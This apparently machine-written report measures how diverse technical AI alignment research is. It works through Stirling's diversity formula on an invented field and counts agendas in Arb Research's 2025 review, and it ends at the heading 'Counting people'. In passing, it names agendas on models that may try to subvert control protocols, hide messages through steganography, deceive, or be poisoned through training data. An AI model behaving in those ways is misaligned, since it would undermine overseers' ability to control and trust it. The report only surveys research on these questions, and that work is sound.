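# Measuring the diversity of technical AI alignment research

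## What it would mean for alignment research to narrow

Technical AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they grow more capable. Researchers work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, small non-profit laboratories and universities. Some train language models to follow written rules. Others study how the models compute internally, attack them to find where they fail, or prove theorems about idealised agents. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, defines the field as technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from doing large unintended harm, and excludes policy and the misuse of AI by people.

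Several researchers have complained that too many people in the field now work on too few kinds of ideas, while others see the field branching out. Deciding which view is right requires some kind of count, and what to count depends on what "narrow" means.

### Agendas and portfolios

The usual unit of measurement is the *research agenda*, a line of work that spans several papers, and often several organisations, with shared methods, aims or people. Arb Research acknowledges that some agendas are much more directed than others. Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network, is a coherent programme, while "iterative alignment", the routine work of nudging a model towards better outputs, is enormous and has no leader.

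A *research portfolio* is all the agendas a field pursues at one time, together with the share of effort each receives. It can change a good deal when people move between agendas, even if no agenda starts or ends.

### The claim of narrowing, and its denial

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) makes the claim most bluntly. Wentworth compares most safety researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argues that they choose easy problems over the ones that plausibly must be solved for humanity to survive.

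Wentworth explains the mechanism with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its ordinary outputs, or the sensors people rely on, give a false picture. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anybody can see that Bob has results, but it is very hard to measure whether they matter for survival. Across a whole field, this selection leaves most people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable. Wentworth adds that a company racing to build powerful AI will favour safety thinkers whose views permit racing, and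 that researchers who glimpse a hard problem tend to flinch from it and then find a reason why the easier version was worth doing.

Wentworth takes the dominance of streetlighting as given, offers no count to support it, and tells doubters that he is not trying to convince them. He alleges that work on the core difficulties has lost out to the rest of the field's portfolio. This is not strictly a complaint about a lack of diversity, since he would still object if the field were spread over fifty quite different easy problems.

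In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett made a more checkable claim in *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*. They listed the groups they knew of that directly try to align AI systems far more capable than people: the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a research bet of the theorist Paul Christiano; probably Sequent, a newly announced organisation; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered individuals. Much of the rest of the safety community, they wrote, evaluates capabilities, assesses risks, studies how misalignment arises, or works on control, meaning protocols for safely getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert them. They declined to call this a mistake. One commenter under *PSA* described a "silent shift" from alignment to "meta-alignment", research that its practitioners expect to help with alignment later.

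Reviewers of Wentworth's post objected that the field grows every year, including agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of agency and optimisation. They also argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems. In a reply to Nguyen and Barnett, a commenter who appears to be Christiano himself estimates that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, because he counts research on aligning present models. But he also grants that incremental methods have drawn much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability. The two sides therefore largely agree about where most of the investment goes, but disagree about which work counts as alignment.

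Abram Demski has also described alignment research branching. In a passage at the end of Arb Research's review, he recalls a decade in which research partners began with a common project and drifted apart over matters of taste. But he adds that his own circle found shared ground again one spring.

A growing field can still narrow, since newcomers may all work on the same topics. Figures in *Whose Safety?* (2026) seem to support Wentworth. Among the safety papers in its sample, the share on agent foundations fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the share would have fallen as much if output on agent foundations had stayed constant while the field grew about thirtyfold (calculated for this report), so the percentages don't show whether agent foundations shrank or other work outgrew it. The 2020 share may also be unstable. *Whose Safety?* warns of this for years with fewer than 50 papers,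 and the smallest total that fits the 2020 percentages is 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations (also calculated here).

### Variety, balance and disparity

Ecologists, economists and energy planners all assess diversity. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) argued that they rely on the same three properties under different names. *Variety* is the number of categories, *balance* is how evenly the whole is divided among them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from one another. Diversity rises when any one of these rises and the other two stay fixed.

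A household's dinners over thirty nights will serve as an example. The table compares an ordinary month with three altered ones.

| Month | Dinners, with number of nights | Variety | Balance | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | spaghetti 10, lasagne 8, fish 6, curry 4, omelette 2 | 5 dishes | uneven | moderate |
| Short menu | spaghetti 10, fish 10, curry 10 | falls to 3 | rises | rises |
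| One favourite | spaghetti 20, lasagne 2, fish 2, curry 2, omelette 1, tacos 1, goulash 1, falafel 1 | rises to 8 | falls | rises |
| All pasta | ten pasta dishes, 3 nights each | rises to 10 | rises | falls |

In any of the months when the diet changed, one diner could fairly complain that it had narrowed, and another could point to two measures of diversity that had risen.

Alignment research could also narrow in one respect while broadening in another. Several small agendas might close because they duplicated others, leaving fewer but more distinct and evenly staffed ones. One agenda might grow rapidly while a few unusual new ones started on the margins. Or work on language models might split into many agendas of similar size and method while work unlike it declined. This last case is closest to Wentworth's fear, but anyone who only counted agendas would report it as growth.

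The other two properties depend on disparity, because nobody can count or weigh categories without first deciding what makes two things different. Stirling points out that twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. "Renewable energy" is one category on some lists and half a dozen on others. The same problem arises in *Whose Safety?*, where robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%, while interpretability and understanding, the study of how models work, fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The field is concentrating if those four kinds of work count as a single effort to attack or constrain models, but it may be spreading out if they count as four agendas.

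However, disparity does not make up for a lack of variety or balance. On Stirling's reasoning, an electricity supply that draws 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones. Similarly, an unusual research agenda adds little diversity to the portfolio if almost nobody works on it.

### What to count

Measuring how balanced research is across approaches requires a unit of effort. A reader of *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, a survey post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how researchers, their hours and philanthropic dollars were divided between approaches. The division can be different for each of these units.

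Papers and posts are the easiest to count because they are public, but counting them tends to miss research at an early and hard-to-describe stage. Arb Research tries to include such research, but admits that it mostly catches work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. In Wentworth's example of two newcomers, Alice and Bob, only Bob's months of work produce anything to count, so a tally of papers will make a field look more concentrated on easy problems than its researchers' time was. Such a tally also leaves out what companies learn while training their products but never publish.

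Counting people captures some of this missing work. For many agendas, Arb Research estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), a measure that adds part-time work together into whole jobs. These estimates can rank agendas differently from its lists of outputs. Safeguards, the classifiers and monitors that screen a model while it is in use, have more than 100 FTEs and 6 listed outputs. Control has between 5 and 50 FTEs and 22 listed outputs. Even at the top of control's range, safeguards have at least twice as many FTEs, but they have less than a third as many listed outputs. Both measures are limited. The FTE estimates are rough, with a tenfold range for control, and Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. The output lists are selections.

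Measuring by funding would show what funders are willing to back, and would probably give more weight to companies, where salaries are high. But the figures are incomplete. Arb Research does not collate public funding data, though a few of its entries mention sums, such as more than $1 million for research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad task can make it misbehave broadly. A company that pays for safety research out of its general budget may have no separate figure for each agenda.

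The field would look even more uneven if measured by compute, the processing power that experiments use. A theorist can work for a year with hardly any, while someone who retrains large models needs a great deal. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that one clever idea will not be enough for alignment, which needs ways to turn growing amounts of compute into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to instructions. If the field took that advice, its research could look well balanced by headcount but lopsided by compute. Most of that compute would also be inside the companies. A commenter under *PSA* noted that outsiders often lack access to large models, and especially the means to train them.

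Whatever the unit of analysis, measured diversity also depends on which research counts as alignment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats research on present harms and social bias as one track of alignment and research on scheming and existential risk as another. In a network analysis of 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, it reports 83.1% homophily, a measure of how far links stay within a single camp. A portfolio that includes both camps has high disparity because their work is so different. Excluding ethics, as most surveys of technical safety do, removes much of that disparity. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out three conceptions of alignment, warns that there are others, and recommends that researchers specify what they want to align and by what measure.

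### Why anyone wants the number, and what diversity costs

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work on systems much more capable than today's. Without knowing the odds, nobody can calculate the best mix of approaches, which is a reason to pursue several dissimilar ones. *On the Economics and Measurement of Diversity*, Stirling's earlier review of the economic literature, lists this hedge against ignorance among the main arguments for diversity. The reply apparently by Christiano applies it to alignment. On this view, it is good that some people work on foundations, because incremental methods have a real chance of never working very well or of breaking down during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The hedge helps only if the approaches fail for different reasons. Ten variants of one training method may all fail together, so disparity between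 approaches matters more here than their number.

Another reason is lock-in. An approach that succeeds early attracts people, tools and money, which make it the easier choice for newcomers whether or not it is better. Bob's continuing grant is a small example. After enough years, it may be very hard for a field to change course, even if many of its members suspect that it should.

Diversity also keeps ideas available for researchers to combine. When an agenda closes, its concepts go out of use and the people who understood them take other jobs, so a later researcher who wants to combine those concepts with something new has to rebuild them first. One commenter under *PSA* made a similar case for scattered independent researchers, arguing that people who work too close together tend to concentrate on similar ideas.

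However, as Stirling points out, diversifying on purpose means moving effort from the options one thinks best to options one rates lower. A field that divides its effort among many agendas also gives up economies of scale and common standards. If *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* is right about what alignment needs, then each engineer who leaves for a small theoretical bet is one fewer working on scaling up. Stirling is also wary of advocates who invoke diversity to support a weak option that they favour for other reasons. Diversity is a property of a whole portfolio, not of any single agenda. How much performance to give up for it depends on how well one expects each agenda to do and how much each adds to the portfolio's diversity, and Stirling regards both as matters of subjective judgement.

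## Stirling's diversity formula, worked on a small portfolio

A formula is unnecessary for comparing two portfolios when one is ahead on every property. Guevara, Hartmann and Mendoza (2016), in *diverse*, compare the occupations of globally famous people from Canada and Uruguay. The Canadians fall into 27 occupations and the Uruguayans into 4, and more than half of the Uruguayans are footballers. Canada therefore has more variety and better balance.

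A research portfolio, like the household's dinners, can improve on one property while getting worse on another. Stirling proposed a formula that combines all three properties and is short enough to work through by hand.

### Ten criteria

According to Stirling, diversity requires variety, balance and disparity, and none of them is sufficient alone. In conservation, for example, a pure disparity measure leaves out population size, so a species with a viable population counts the same as one without.

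Older indices each omit at least one of variety, balance and disparity. A species count captures only variety. The Shannon and Simpson indices, which ecologists use widely, combine variety with balance but treat all categories as equally different. The economist Martin Weitzman's index measures disparity but not balance, and it assumes that the categories form a branching tree, which species do but technologies and research agendas do not.

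Stirling therefore set out ten criteria for a better measure:

- **Zero points.** The measure should be zero when there is only one category, and zero when all the elements are effectively identical.
- **Direction.** It should rise with each of the three properties when the other two stay fixed, which for balance means a peak at equal shares.
- **Room for judgement.** It should accept any view of which differences matter, and give the same answer however people partition the same elements into categories. It should let users weight the three properties openly, and combine easily with other things they value.
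- **Simplicity.** It should be no more complicated than the other criteria require.

### The formula

The formula that Stirling offers is:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of effort that agendas i and j receive, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The sum counts each pair of different agendas once. To get the distances, Stirling would score each category on a set of attributes, treat the scores as coordinates, and measure the straight-line distance between each pair of points. The distances below run from 0 for identical agendas to 1 for the most different.

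D is half the average distance between the agendas of two pieces of work drawn at random from the whole field. The distance counts as zero if both pieces belong to the same agenda.

The statistician C. R. Rao had derived the same basic measure in 1982, but Stirling learned this only after a journal had accepted his paper. Researchers who study publication data now usually call the measure Rao-Stirling diversity. Rao's version counts each pair in both orders, so it equals 2D. Two published values for the same data can therefore differ by a factor of two.

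### An invented field over two years

Suppose a small field has four agendas. Two of them, sparse coding and reverse engineering, belong to interpretability. Sparse coding breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Reverse engineering works out what the network's parts compute. The other two agendas are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and agent foundations. In the second year, a third interpretability agenda appears. The field is invented, and all its figures were invented or calculated for this report.

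| Agenda | Share in year 1 | Share in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Reverse engineering | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| New interpretability agenda | none | 0.20 |
| Capability evaluations | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Agent foundations | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Let the distance between any two interpretability agendas be 0.2, the distance from interpretability to evaluations 0.7, and the distance from agent foundations to everything else 1. In year 1, sparse coding and reverse engineering together contribute 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024 to D. Sparse coding and agent foundations contribute more, 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.04, even though agent foundations is a third the size of reverse engineering. The next table groups all the pairs.

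| Pairs | Contribution in year 1 | Contribution in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Within interpretability | 0.0240 | 0.0420 |
| Interpretability with evaluations | 0.0980 | 0.1008 |
| Agent foundations with all others | 0.0900 | 0.0196 |
| **D** | **0.2120** | **0.1624** |

The new agenda adds a little diversity within interpretability, but the decline of agent foundations removes about four times as much, so D falls by nearly a quarter.

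Stirling also gives a general form with two exponents:

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ^α (pᵢ pⱼ)^β

Setting an exponent to 0 turns the factor it applies to into 1, so that factor no longer affects the sum. The four combinations of 0 and 1 are meant to measure variety, balance, disparity and overall diversity separately.

| α | β | What stays in the sum | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | number of pairs (variety) | 6 | 10 |
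| 0 | 1 | shares (balance) | 0.350 | 0.374 |
| 1 | 0 | distances (disparity) | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 1 | both (D) | 0.212 | 0.162 |

Three of the four figures rise while D falls, but the figures don't perfectly isolate each property. The disparity version adds up distances, so any new agenda that is not identical to all the others raises it. It rose here even though the average distance between agendas fell from 0.77 to 0.67. The balance version also rises with the number of agendas. Stirling's own labels for these two, "disparity-weighted variety" and "balance-weighted variety", are more accurate.

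Values of α between 0 and 1 give distance an intermediate weight. In this example, the two years tie when α is about 0.19. Below that, distance has so little weight that year 2 scores as more diverse.

### Effective numbers

You can measure how concentrated the field is without any distances. The usual measure is the sum of squared shares, which is the chance that two randomly drawn pieces of work belong to the same agenda. *The repeat rate*, a short note on the measure's history, lists the Hirschman-Herfindahl index and the Simpson index among its names. American regulators use it to judge how concentrated a market is. In this report it is called the *concentration index*. It is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30 for year 1 and 0.253 for year 2.

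The *effective number of agendas* is one divided by the concentration index. It is the number of equally sized agendas that would be just as concentrated. In the invented field it rises from 3.3 in year 1 to 4.0 in year 2, so by this measure the field has broadened.

Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that indices such as Simpson's are not diversities and become intuitive only after conversion into effective numbers. If a field of twenty equal and unrelated agendas lost ten of them, one minus the concentration index would fall only from 0.95 to 0.90, while the effective number would fall from 20 to 10. D has the same drawback. On this scale of distances it stays below 0.5 however many agendas there are, so percentage changes in D are hard to interpret.

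Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity* provides an effective number that accounts for similarity. The calculation starts with the ordinariness of each species, which is its average similarity to an individual drawn at random from the whole community. If similarity is one minus distance, the ordinariness in year 1 is 0.70 for sparse coding, 0.68 for reverse engineering, 0.41 for evaluations and 0.10 for agent foundations. Agent foundations has zero similarity to the others, so its ordinariness equals its share of the portfolio.

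The average of these figures, weighted by share, is 0.576. This is the expected similarity of two random pieces of work. Since 2D is their expected distance, the average ordinariness must equal 1 − 2D, and its reciprocal is the *similarity-adjusted effective number*:

1 / (1 − 2D)

The distance-adjusted effective number falls from 1.7 in year 1 to 1.5 in year 2. The five agendas of year 2 are about as diverse as one and a half equally sized agendas with nothing in common. If every distance were 1, the formula would give the ordinary effective number. The ordinary number therefore assumes that all agendas are equally different from one another, so that sparse coding differs from reverse engineering as much as it does from agent foundations.

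Leinster and Cobbold treat this number as one member of a family. With oᵢ for the ordinariness of agenda i, the general formula is:

(Σ pᵢ oᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

The user chooses q, which sets how much weight common categories get relative to rare ones. The formula above is the case q = 2. At q = 0, rare categories count almost as much as common ones, and as q grows without limit, only the most ordinary category matters. (The formula is undefined at q = 1 and at infinity, so its limits are used there instead.) They recommend calculating diversity across the whole range of q, because which of two communities is more diverse can depend on q.

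| q | Unadjusted, year 1 | Unadjusted, year 2 | Adjusted, year 1 | Adjusted, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| infinity | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The field broadens at every value of q in the table when distances between agendas are ignored, but when they are included it narrows at every value except zero, where the two years are nearly equal. The results therefore differ because of how similar the agendas are to one another, and changing the weight given to rare agendas would not make them agree.

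Diversity rankings from real data can reverse in the same way. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed a survey of one subfamily of butterflies in the Ecuadorian rainforest. When all species were treated as equally different, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every q. Setting the similarity between species in the same genus to 0.5 made the understorey more diverse for q above about 1, because most butterflies in the canopy belong to a single genus. They admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but argue that ignoring similarity is also an extreme assumption.

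### Splitting an agenda in two

Suppose a reviewer lists sparse coding in year 1 as two agendas with a share of 0.2 each, while the research itself stays the same. If the two halves are identical, the distance between them is 0 and their pair adds nothing to D. Every other pair that involved sparse coding becomes two pairs, each contributing half as much as before. So D stays at 0.212 and the adjusted number at 1.7, but the unadjusted effective number rises from 3.3 to 4.5.

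Leinster and Cobbold give an example from biology. A community has three species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and then biologists reclassify the largest as two species with shares of 0.3 each. If all species are treated as totally dissimilar, the effective number of species at q = 2 rises from 2.2 to 3.6 (calculated for this report). If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 2.3.

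This is useful for comparing surveys of alignment research, since reviewers may draw finer distinctions from one year to the next. But reviewers must still decide how different the two halves are, so the problem of how many agendas to count becomes a problem of how to set the distances between them. If the distance between the halves of sparse coding is 0.05, D is 0.214. At 0.2, the usual distance within interpretability in this example, D is 0.220. At 1, D is 0.252 and the adjusted number rises to 2.0.

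The distances also determine whether a new agenda adds diversity. If a small new agenda recruits from all existing agendas in proportion to their size, it raises D only if its average distance from existing work is greater than 2D, the average distance between two pieces of that work. In year 1, 2D is 0.424. A third interpretability agenda would have an average distance of 0.38, so it would lower D even though it raised variety. A second evaluations agenda, 0.2 away from the first, would have an average distance of 0.63 and would raise D.

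Leinster and Cobbold answer the objection that this makes diversity too subjective by arguing that diversity is subjective, since it depends on which characteristics matter for the question. For example, strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical across the whole genome but can differ greatly in the region that determines how the immune system recognises them. A researcher interested in immunity should measure similarity in that region. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, objects to pairwise distances altogether because they do not record in what way two categories are alike.

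### Where D peaks

Stirling wrote that D can readily be shown to meet seven of his criteria, including the one on balance. That criterion implies that, for a given set of agendas, D should be highest when their shares are equal. D meets this requirement if all the distances between agendas are equal, but not in general.

In a portfolio of three agendas, two are 0.2 apart and the third is at distance 1 from both. With equal shares of effort, D is (0.2 + 1 + 1) / 9 = 0.244. If the third agenda instead gets 47% of the effort and the other two get about 26% each, the shares are less even, but D rises to 0.263, the highest possible value for these distances.

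A short derivation shows where the 47% comes from. Let c be the share of the odd agenda and d the distance between the other two, which have (1 − c)/2 each. Then:

D = d((1 − c)/2)² + c(1 − c)

Setting the slope to zero gives c = (2 − d)/(4 − d). When d is 0.2, this is 1.8/3.8, or about 47%. When d is 1, all three agendas are equally different and the best share is a third. As d shrinks towards zero, the best share rises towards a half.

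The information scientist Ronald Rousseau proved the general point in *The repeat rate*, where he accepts D as a diversity measure but shows that it fails the balance criterion. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018) report in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* that Rousseau also concluded that balance "simply is not present" in the measure and is not essential to diversity.

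Whether this is a fault depends on what one means by balance, but a rising D does not necessarily mean that effort is spreading more evenly. Giving an agenda a larger share can also raise D merely because the agenda is unusual, regardless of its quality. For the four agendas of year 1, the shares that maximise D are 38% for agent foundations, 28% for evaluations and 17% for each interpretability agenda.

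One defence of this result is that two of the three agendas are nearly identical, so giving each agenda a third of the effort would put two-thirds of it into almost a single approach. If the point of diversity is to hedge against an approach failing, it makes more sense to split the effort closer to evenly between the similar pair and the third agenda.

The balance criterion conflicts with the partitioning criterion. Suppose that two of the three agendas are identical. If splitting an agenda makes no difference, the portfolio really contains two agendas, and by the balance criterion its diversity should peak when each has half. But applying the balance criterion to the three listed agendas puts the peak at a third each. No measure can satisfy both criteria unless we forbid listing identical agendas separately, and even then a measure that changes smoothly with distance will fail for agendas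 that are almost identical.

Leydesdorff and colleagues would rather keep balance. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) had already objected that D multiplies only two factors, distances and shares, and that two factors cannot cover three concepts. Their alternative measures each property separately and multiplies the results:

(agendas present / agendas available) × (1 − Gini coefficient) × average distance

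The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 as a single agenda takes the whole portfolio. The new measure does peak at equal shares. Its proponents support it with the patent portfolios of twenty cities. D had ranked Rotterdam and Jerusalem above Shanghai and Paris, which they found unsatisfying, whereas the new measure put Shanghai first and Rotterdam sixteenth. This is weak support because readers must already know which cities are diverse.

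On the invented field, the alternative measure rises from 0.46 to 0.49 if we treat the five agendas of year 2 as the available ones. This contradicts D because the measure's average distance ignores each agenda's share of effort. Agent foundations adds as much to that average with 2% of the effort as it did with 10%, which is the weakness Stirling found in pure disparity measures. Splitting sparse coding into identical halves would also raise the measure, from 0.46 to 0.55.

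D seems the better choice for judging whether alignment research has narrowed. Lists of agendas change from one survey to the next, so a measure that responds to relabelling could rise even if research had not broadened. Anybody who cares about evenness for its own sake can report the unadjusted effective number alongside D.

### Diversity against expected performance

To weigh diversity against the performance it costs, Stirling values a whole system as the sum of two parts:

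V = Σᵢ Σ_c w_c sᵢ_c pᵢ + δ Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ^α (pᵢ pⱼ)^β ιᵢⱼ

In the first part, sᵢ_c is how well option i performs on criterion c, w_c is the importance of that criterion, and pᵢ is the option's share as before. This part gives the average performance of the portfolio. The second part is the diversity measure with two additions. The coefficient δ (delta) converts diversity into units of performance, so it sets how much performance one would give up for more diversity. The multiplier ιᵢⱼ (iota) is normally 1, but it is above 1 for options that help each other and below 1 for options that interfere with each other.

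Suppose a funder of the invented field expects 6 points of progress from each interpretability agenda, 5 from each evaluations agenda and 2 from each agent foundations agenda, and ignores interactions. Expected performance then rises from 5.40 in year 1 to 5.74 in year 2, so a funder who considered only performance would prefer year 2. Because D fell by 0.0496, the two portfolios have equal value when δ is 0.34 / 0.0496, or about 6.9. If δ is higher, the funder should prefer year 1.

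The funder could also choose the best shares of the four year 1 agendas for each value of δ. When δ is below about 1.7, the best portfolio is all interpretability. Evaluations enter at about 1.7 and agent foundations at about 5.7. When δ is 20, the best portfolio is 43% interpretability, 30% evaluations and 27% agent foundations. As δ grows large, the shares approach those that maximise D alone.

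Stirling illustrates the method with a hypothetical landscape with four types of habitat and a hypothetical British electricity supply with 29 options. In the landscape, he gives woodland and intensive grazing an interaction of 1.2, because having both is worth more than the value of each added together. In the electricity example, some options also have limits, such as existing hydropower, which can provide at most 1% of the supply however much diversity it would add. For alignment research, such a limit might be the number of people able to work on an agenda.

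Someone might set δ low because they trust the performance estimates, or high because they doubt them or want the other benefits of diversity, such as avoiding lock-in. Stirling also allows diversity to count against a system if diversity's net effects are bad. The calculation shows people what their own scores, weights and distances imply. Stirling does not claim that it finds a portfolio that is best for everyone.

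### No definitive index

Stirling also doubts that any index could combine variety, balance and disparity in a uniquely robust way. Even the familiar indices implicitly weight variety against balance, and analysts seldom explore how much that weighting matters. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* cites an example from his earlier work in which one system ranks highest if variety has priority and another if balance does.

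He therefore describes his formula as a heuristic. People with settled views on weights and distances can use it like an ordinary index, while others can use it to vary the assumptions and see which conclusions still hold.

In the invented field, diversity still falls from year 1 to year 2 under quite large changes to the assumptions. It falls for any α between about 0.19 and 1. It also falls for any distance between interpretability agendas up to 0.75. Above that, D would rise, but a distance that large would mean that two interpretability agendas differ more from each other than either does from capability evaluations.

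## The 2025 shallow review: counting agendas in a single year

Arb Research's 2025 shallow review provides a real portfolio to replace the invented one. It lists the field's research agendas, the papers and posts under each, and, for most agendas, an estimate of how many people work on them. This is enough to calculate variety and balance. The review doesn't give distances between agendas, so calculating disparity requires further assumptions. Below, the output counts for individual agendas and the staff estimates come from the review, while the totals, shares and effective numbers are this report's own calculations.

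### How the review was made

The review covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The team collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 safety researchers. It added every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and every post about AI on its larger sister site, LessWrong. It also drew on four other people's running lists of links, some conference and workshop pages, and a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports many of the agendas covered, paid for the review.

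The team gathered about 300 links by hand, then wrote software to collect and sort the rest. A language model discarded irrelevant links and assigned the others to provisional agendas. This step missed things systematically, so the team kept the filter lenient, read everything that passed it, and reclassified the papers by hand. Arb Research reports that it included about 700 of more than 2,000 links. Elsewhere it mentions 3,300 candidate links and a finished review of about 800, so it kept somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths of the links.

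The team drafted its list of agendas from the previous year's list, its own knowledge and the first batch of papers. Members then divided up the agendas, splitting and merging some of them. At roughly two hours per entry, the whole list would have taken about 150 hours. Ten friends in the field read the draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. The categories therefore reflect informed but quick judgement.

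The list groups agendas under broad headings, and the same work can appear in several places. For example, a paper on how models pass on traits through hidden signals in training data appears under emergent misalignment, model psychopathology (the study of odd model behaviour) and tests for steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary text). At least four of the six outputs listed under debate also appear under an agenda about using existing models to align later ones. Adding up the entries therefore overstates the number of distinct works.

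### Seventy-four agendas

The tree has 74 agendas with a total of 772 listings. This excludes another 54 listings that the review files under AI companies, because many of them also appear under an agenda. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025), a page on the review's website, gives the same counts as the post for all twelve evaluation agendas.

The table shows the five largest agendas and five of the smallest.

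| Agenda | What researchers do | Listed outputs | Share of listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various redteams | attack current models to see what goes wrong | 57 | 7.4% |
| Sparse coding | break a network's activity into separate features | 44 | 5.7% |
| Capability evals | test what models can do | 34 | 4.4% |
| Reverse engineering | work out what a network's parts compute | 33 | 4.3% |
| Control | get safe work out of models that may be hostile | 22 | 2.8% |
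| Causal abstractions | match a network to a simpler causal model | 3 | 0.4% |
| Self-replication evals | test whether models can copy themselves | 3 | 0.4% |
| Data poisoning defence | keep malicious examples out of training data | 3 | 0.4% |
| Scientist AI | build systems that explain the world but do not act in it | 2 | 0.3% |
| LLM introspection training | train models to describe their own workings | 2 | 0.3% |

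The concentration index is 0.024, which gives an effective number of about 42 agendas, so by this count no agenda comes close to dominating the field. The four largest agendas account for 22% of the listings, and the 25 agendas with five outputs or fewer account for 13%.

A high count does not always mean that researchers have confidence in an agenda. Several of the 44 papers under sparse coding question whether the method works, and one found that the same data can yield different features on different training runs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results the same year and announced that it was giving this work lower priority. Outputs also appear some time after the work behind them, so an agenda's count can be highest when people are already leaving it.

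The figure of 42 depends on how the reviewers divided the work into agendas. Four entries are partly or wholly catch-alls: "various redteams", "other evals" (20 listings), "other interpretability" (19) and "other corrigibility" (9), which concerns AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Arb Research describes "other interpretability" as work that does not fit well elsewhere, and it includes methods borrowed from physics, a philosopher's paper and an essay by the head of Anthropic. Together the four entries hold 105 listings, or 14% of the total. If each of those listings were its own agenda, the effective number would be 58. That assumption is extreme, because many of the redteaming papers plainly resemble one another. Merging sparse coding with reverse engineering would instead lower the number to 35.

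### The same listings in seven families

The agendas fall into seven broad families. These include black-box safety, which works with a model's behaviour and training, and white-box safety, or interpretability, which studies the model's internals. "Safety by construction" aims to build systems with some assurance of safety, and "make AI solve it" uses AI systems to supervise or explain others. The multi-agent family covers interactions among many AI systems and people, including work on whose values a system should follow.

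| Family | Agendas | Listed outputs | Effective number of agendas within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 17.8 |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 8.9 |
| Evals | 12 | 183 | 6.1 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8.1 |
| Multi-agent first | 6 | 62 | 5.8 |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 4.3 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2.6 |

The three largest families account for 79% of the listings, and the effective number of families is about 4.5. Evals is the least balanced family internally, because redteaming alone makes up nearly a third of its listings. The theory family is close to evenly divided.

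Three of the groups inside black-box safety could also count as families: model psychology (64 listings), better data (24) and goal robustness (28). Model psychology covers the values, characters and quirks of language models. Goal robustness covers attempts to make systems pursue the right goal even when it is imperfectly specified. Counting these three separately gives ten families and an effective number of about 6.

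The same listings can therefore be used to argue that the field is diverse, by quoting 42, or that it is concentrated, by quoting 4.5. The two numbers rest on opposite assumptions about disparity. The higher one is calculated as if two interpretability agendas were completely different, and the lower one as if they were identical. The similarity-adjusted effective number covers the cases in between. Suppose any two agendas in the same family have the same fixed similarity, and agendas in different families have none.

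| Similarity within a family | Similarity-adjusted effective number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 |

Even a similarity of 0.1 between agendas in the same family nearly halves the result. Two listings drawn at random belong to the same agenda only 2.4% of the time but to the same family 22% of the time, so a small similarity within families has a large effect. Anyone who thinks that agendas in a family have even a little in common should expect a figure well below 42.

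For any given similarity, the true figure is probably lower than the one in the table, because the families also overlap. White-box safety includes lie detectors, evals includes tests for deception, and one benchmark for lie detectors appears under both.

### Counting people

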